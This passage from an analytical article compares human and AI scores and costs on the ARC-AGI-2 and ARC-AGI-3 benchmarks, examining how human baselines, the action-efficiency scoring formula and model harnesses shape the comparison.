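These human cost figures include only participants' pay. They leave out recruitment, staff, software, the work of writing the puzzles, and the San Diego venue, which a property company provided. The usage charges listed for AI systems likewise exclude costs that customers don't pay directly, such as the research behind a model. The launch table has a single cost column for both benchmarks, so it also lists $17 beside H-ARC's 64.2% average, although that testing cost about $2 per task.

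## 2025 and 2026: AI passes the human figures, and ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

On ARC-AGI-2, AI systems passed the average human tester in December 2025 or early 2026, depending on which average is used. By December 2026, they could beat that average at a cost of well under a dollar per task. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, scores players on how few actions they need, and the best AI score rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months. The Foundation also gives humans a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that score measures something other than how few actions they need. Fewer than half of the published human attempts finished the game.

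### ARC-AGI-2 scores and costs

Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The same model had come within a few points of the crowdworker average on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose quickly after that:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| November 2025 | Competition winner (private set) | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
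| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, cheaper run | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, costlier run | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – | – |
| December 2026 | Competition winner (private set) | 91.25% | $0.21–0.42 | $0.23–0.46 |

The last column is the cost per task divided by the score.

GPT-5.2's better run scored one point above the 53% human average that the LessWrong author calculated, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* concluded that AI had overtaken people in both capability and cost. But GPT-5.2 was at least six points below the more likely human range of 60% to 66%. In early 2026, a later system scored 72.9%, which is above that range, and the scores of about 85% that followed are above every human average the Foundation has published.

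It is harder to say when AI got below the human cost of $17, because a low cost means little without a decent score. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without neural networks that costs $0.000035 per task and solves 13% of the public evaluation tasks. GPT-5.2's more expensive run cost $15.72 per task but $29 per solved task, and the human $17 is probably also a cost per solved task. The cheaper run cost $3.59 per solved task, within the $2 to $5 that the Foundation thinks people could work for, but its score of 52.9% matched only the lowest of the human averages.

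*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Foundation released the results of the 2026 competition on 4 December, and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set. The Foundation had matched the three sets for human difficulty, so the human average of 60% to 66% should apply to the private set as well.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the compute limit for competition entries as $50 for 120 evaluation tasks, or about $0.42 per task. Case and Danger write that a contest run covers 240 tasks, counting both the semi-private and private sets, which would halve the cost to $0.21 per task. The lower figure is closer to the $0.20 per task that *ARC Prize 2025* gives for the previous winner. If the limit stayed the same for the final 2026 runs, Chen's system cost between 1/80 and 1/40 of the $17 per task for humans.

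Four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets that score as the contest's objective and the condition for a $150,000 bonus, but cites no human measurement for it. The 2024 contest on ARC-AGI-1 used the same threshold, which on ARC-AGI-2 is about 20 points above the average tester's score. A system at 70% has already beaten the average person, and raising its score to 85% doesn't take it past any other human baseline.

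No system in the table has reached the panel's 100%, but there is no record of any one person reaching it either.

### Practice and unintended rules

The Foundation doesn't accept the high scores as evidence of human-like learning, because it believes frontier models have trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen without any leak of the hidden tasks. A developer asks a model to write new puzzles in the ARC style and solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The developer then repeats the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. Most hidden tasks then resemble something the model has already seen.

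The paper says this has happened to both earlier benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally", and offers one piece of evidence. ARC files store colours as numbers. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's numbering.

This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC data. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trained to solve ARC tasks, because the public tasks and the code for displaying them have been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages. It also can't show how many points the exposure added to the model's score.

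Competitors build their entries for these puzzles, so there is nothing to suspect there. The 2025 winners, for instance, trained a fairly small model on synthetic data. Chen's 91.25% therefore measures what an engineer can build for a known type of puzzle on a small budget.

The human testers had a short tutorial and then saw about 20 tasks. If the Foundation is right about the training, ARC-AGI-2 scores no longer compare people and models with equal experience, as Chollet intended. The scores still measure skill, since a model that solves 95.8% of tasks it has never seen is better at ARC-AGI-2 than an ordinary person who is new to the test, however the model was trained.

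It is unclear how much practice would help people. The CogARC sessions suggest that a couple of hours makes little difference. Nobody has tested people after weeks of training with feedback, which would be a fairer comparison with a trained model.

A solver can also get the right grid from the wrong rule. The models in Beger and colleagues' ConceptARC comparison did this more often than people, though those models are well behind the current ones. Such shortcuts matter more for predicting how a model would do on a different kind of puzzle, where they may stop working, than for the score itself. A shortcut that fails on the hidden test grid gets no credit, so a model at 95.8% can't have many that fail.

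### The human study for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, which the Foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each environment has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Twenty-five environments are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private.

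ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco (the technical paper gives 486). Each 90-minute session paid about $130, plus $5 for each environment completed. Participants had not seen the environments before and got one attempt at each, but they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to wrap up each attempt after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. They received the same basic information as the AI systems, and the organisers did not mention ARC or AI.

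The Foundation kept an environment only if at least two people, working independently, finished every level. About ten people tried each environment it kept. The developers started with 414 candidates and revised or dropped those that failed. As with ARC-AGI-2, this selection guarantees that humans can solve 100% of the environments.

ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public environments give a very different picture of the typical tester. Testers finished the environment in 145 of the 342 plays listed, or 42%. One environment accounts for 54 of the plays, but this doesn't skew the result much, since the average of the 25 completion rates is 45%. All ten people who tried the easiest environment finished it, compared with two of the fourteen who tried the hardest.

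Even 42% may overstate how well the average person would do on the hidden environments, which are used to score AI, because the Foundation deliberately made the public ones easier. It also excluded sessions in which people clicked quickly through environments with little effort, and it didn't count plays of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. Both choices are reasonable, but they mostly remove failures.

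### How the score works

Finishing is only part of the ARC-AGI-3 score. Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) also compares the number of actions a player took on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it gets (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. With 20 actions it would get 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio so that slow trial and error earns very little. A level the AI doesn't finish scores zero.

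The environment score is an average of the level scores weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In an environment with five levels, a player who finishes only the first four can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. The total score is the unweighted average over all environments.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result. ARC Prize changed it to the median in April 2026, after noticing that an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route on at least one level. One lucky tester could therefore set a baseline that an unlucky player couldn't match, however well they reasoned.

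The term "median human" is a little misleading because the median covers only the people who finished the level. When four or five people finish, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the third-best result as the baseline, even if ten people tried the level. When only two or three finish, the old and new rules both use the second-best result, so the change made no difference on the hardest levels. ARC Prize says this change and another to the cap on level scores together raised results by about half a percentage point.

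The second change raised the cap from 100% to 115%, to let a player who does very well on most levels make up for a poor one. The published descriptions disagree on how it works. The text of the technical paper says that level scores run from 0% to 115%, and the scoring page says a level can receive "at most 1.15". But the paper's formula is

level score = min(1.15, human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

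which limits the ratio before squaring it and so allows a level score of up to 132%.

The difference can be large. Suppose an AI finishes the first four levels of a five-level environment in far fewer actions than the baseline, then needs twice the baseline on the fifth. If the cap applies to the score, the AI scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 85% on the environment. The formula gives 96.5%. Three of the Foundation's explanations put the limit at 115%, so the formula is probably wrong, though only checking the scoring code could confirm this.

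On either reading, an AI no longer has to match the baseline on every level to score a total of 100%, contrary to ARC Prize's explanation of the change. An AI that reaches the 115% cap on the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

### What an average person would score

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation chose its measure to get the result. The complaint is that the human figure is 100% by definition and that the paper never reports an average human score. The accusation of cooking the numbers goes too far, given that the Foundation explains its rule and has published the runs that expose its limits. The missing average is a real gap.

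The public results give a rough upper limit for the average tester's score. ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed in the five public environments that had exactly ten plays each. If players lost points only through the limit for unfinished levels, and none for wasted actions, the average tester would score about 67% on these environments. The true figure must be lower, because many players took more actions than the baseline. These five environments were also easier than most, with 56% of plays finishing.

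So the human average on ARC-AGI-3 is below two-thirds on the public environments, and probably lower on the hidden ones. This made no practical difference at launch, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, far below any plausible human average. The human average does matter for interpreting later scores.

### AI scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for the same model on the semi-private environments because they used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

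| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of a public environment once it could keep its reasoning. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that environment. Eight of the eleven people who tried it finished all six.

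The Foundation has good reason to distrust harnesses. One that researchers had built around three public environments raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another environment, but left it at 0% on yet another. Such harnesses contain their designers' ideas about the games. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves adds no such ideas, and human testers could also remember what they had been thinking. The adapter score therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

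The choice hardly affects whether AI has passed the average person. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the harder, hidden environments is close to the 67% ceiling for people on five of the easier ones, and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% is well above it. On the adapter, the leading models are near the top of the scale. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which fits a score of 99.9% now that high scores on some levels can offset low scores on others.

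A score of 100% for an AI thus means that it finished every level of every environment, using about as few actions overall as the median person who finished each level. For people, 100% means that at least two testers finished each environment, however many actions they took. Probably no individual tester could match what GPT-6.2 Astra did across all 55 semi-private environments, although no one has been asked to try.

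RHAE doesn't measure cost or thinking time. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The number of actions partly affects cost, because each move requires another call to the model. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting cost $26,098. Its run at the medium setting scored only 38.6% but cost $48,090, because the model needed many more moves.

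The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 environments. The Foundation hasn't published a human cost per environment, but its totals allow an estimate. The paper records 2,893 attempts by 486 people, who received $115 to $140 each for attending. If each person came once and 42% of attempts succeeded, their pay works out to $50 to $60 per finished environment. Even if only one attempt in five succeeded on the hidden environments, the figure would be $100 to $120. On ARC-AGI-3, unlike on ARC-AGI-2, the AI that beat people on the official score still cost several times as much as they did.
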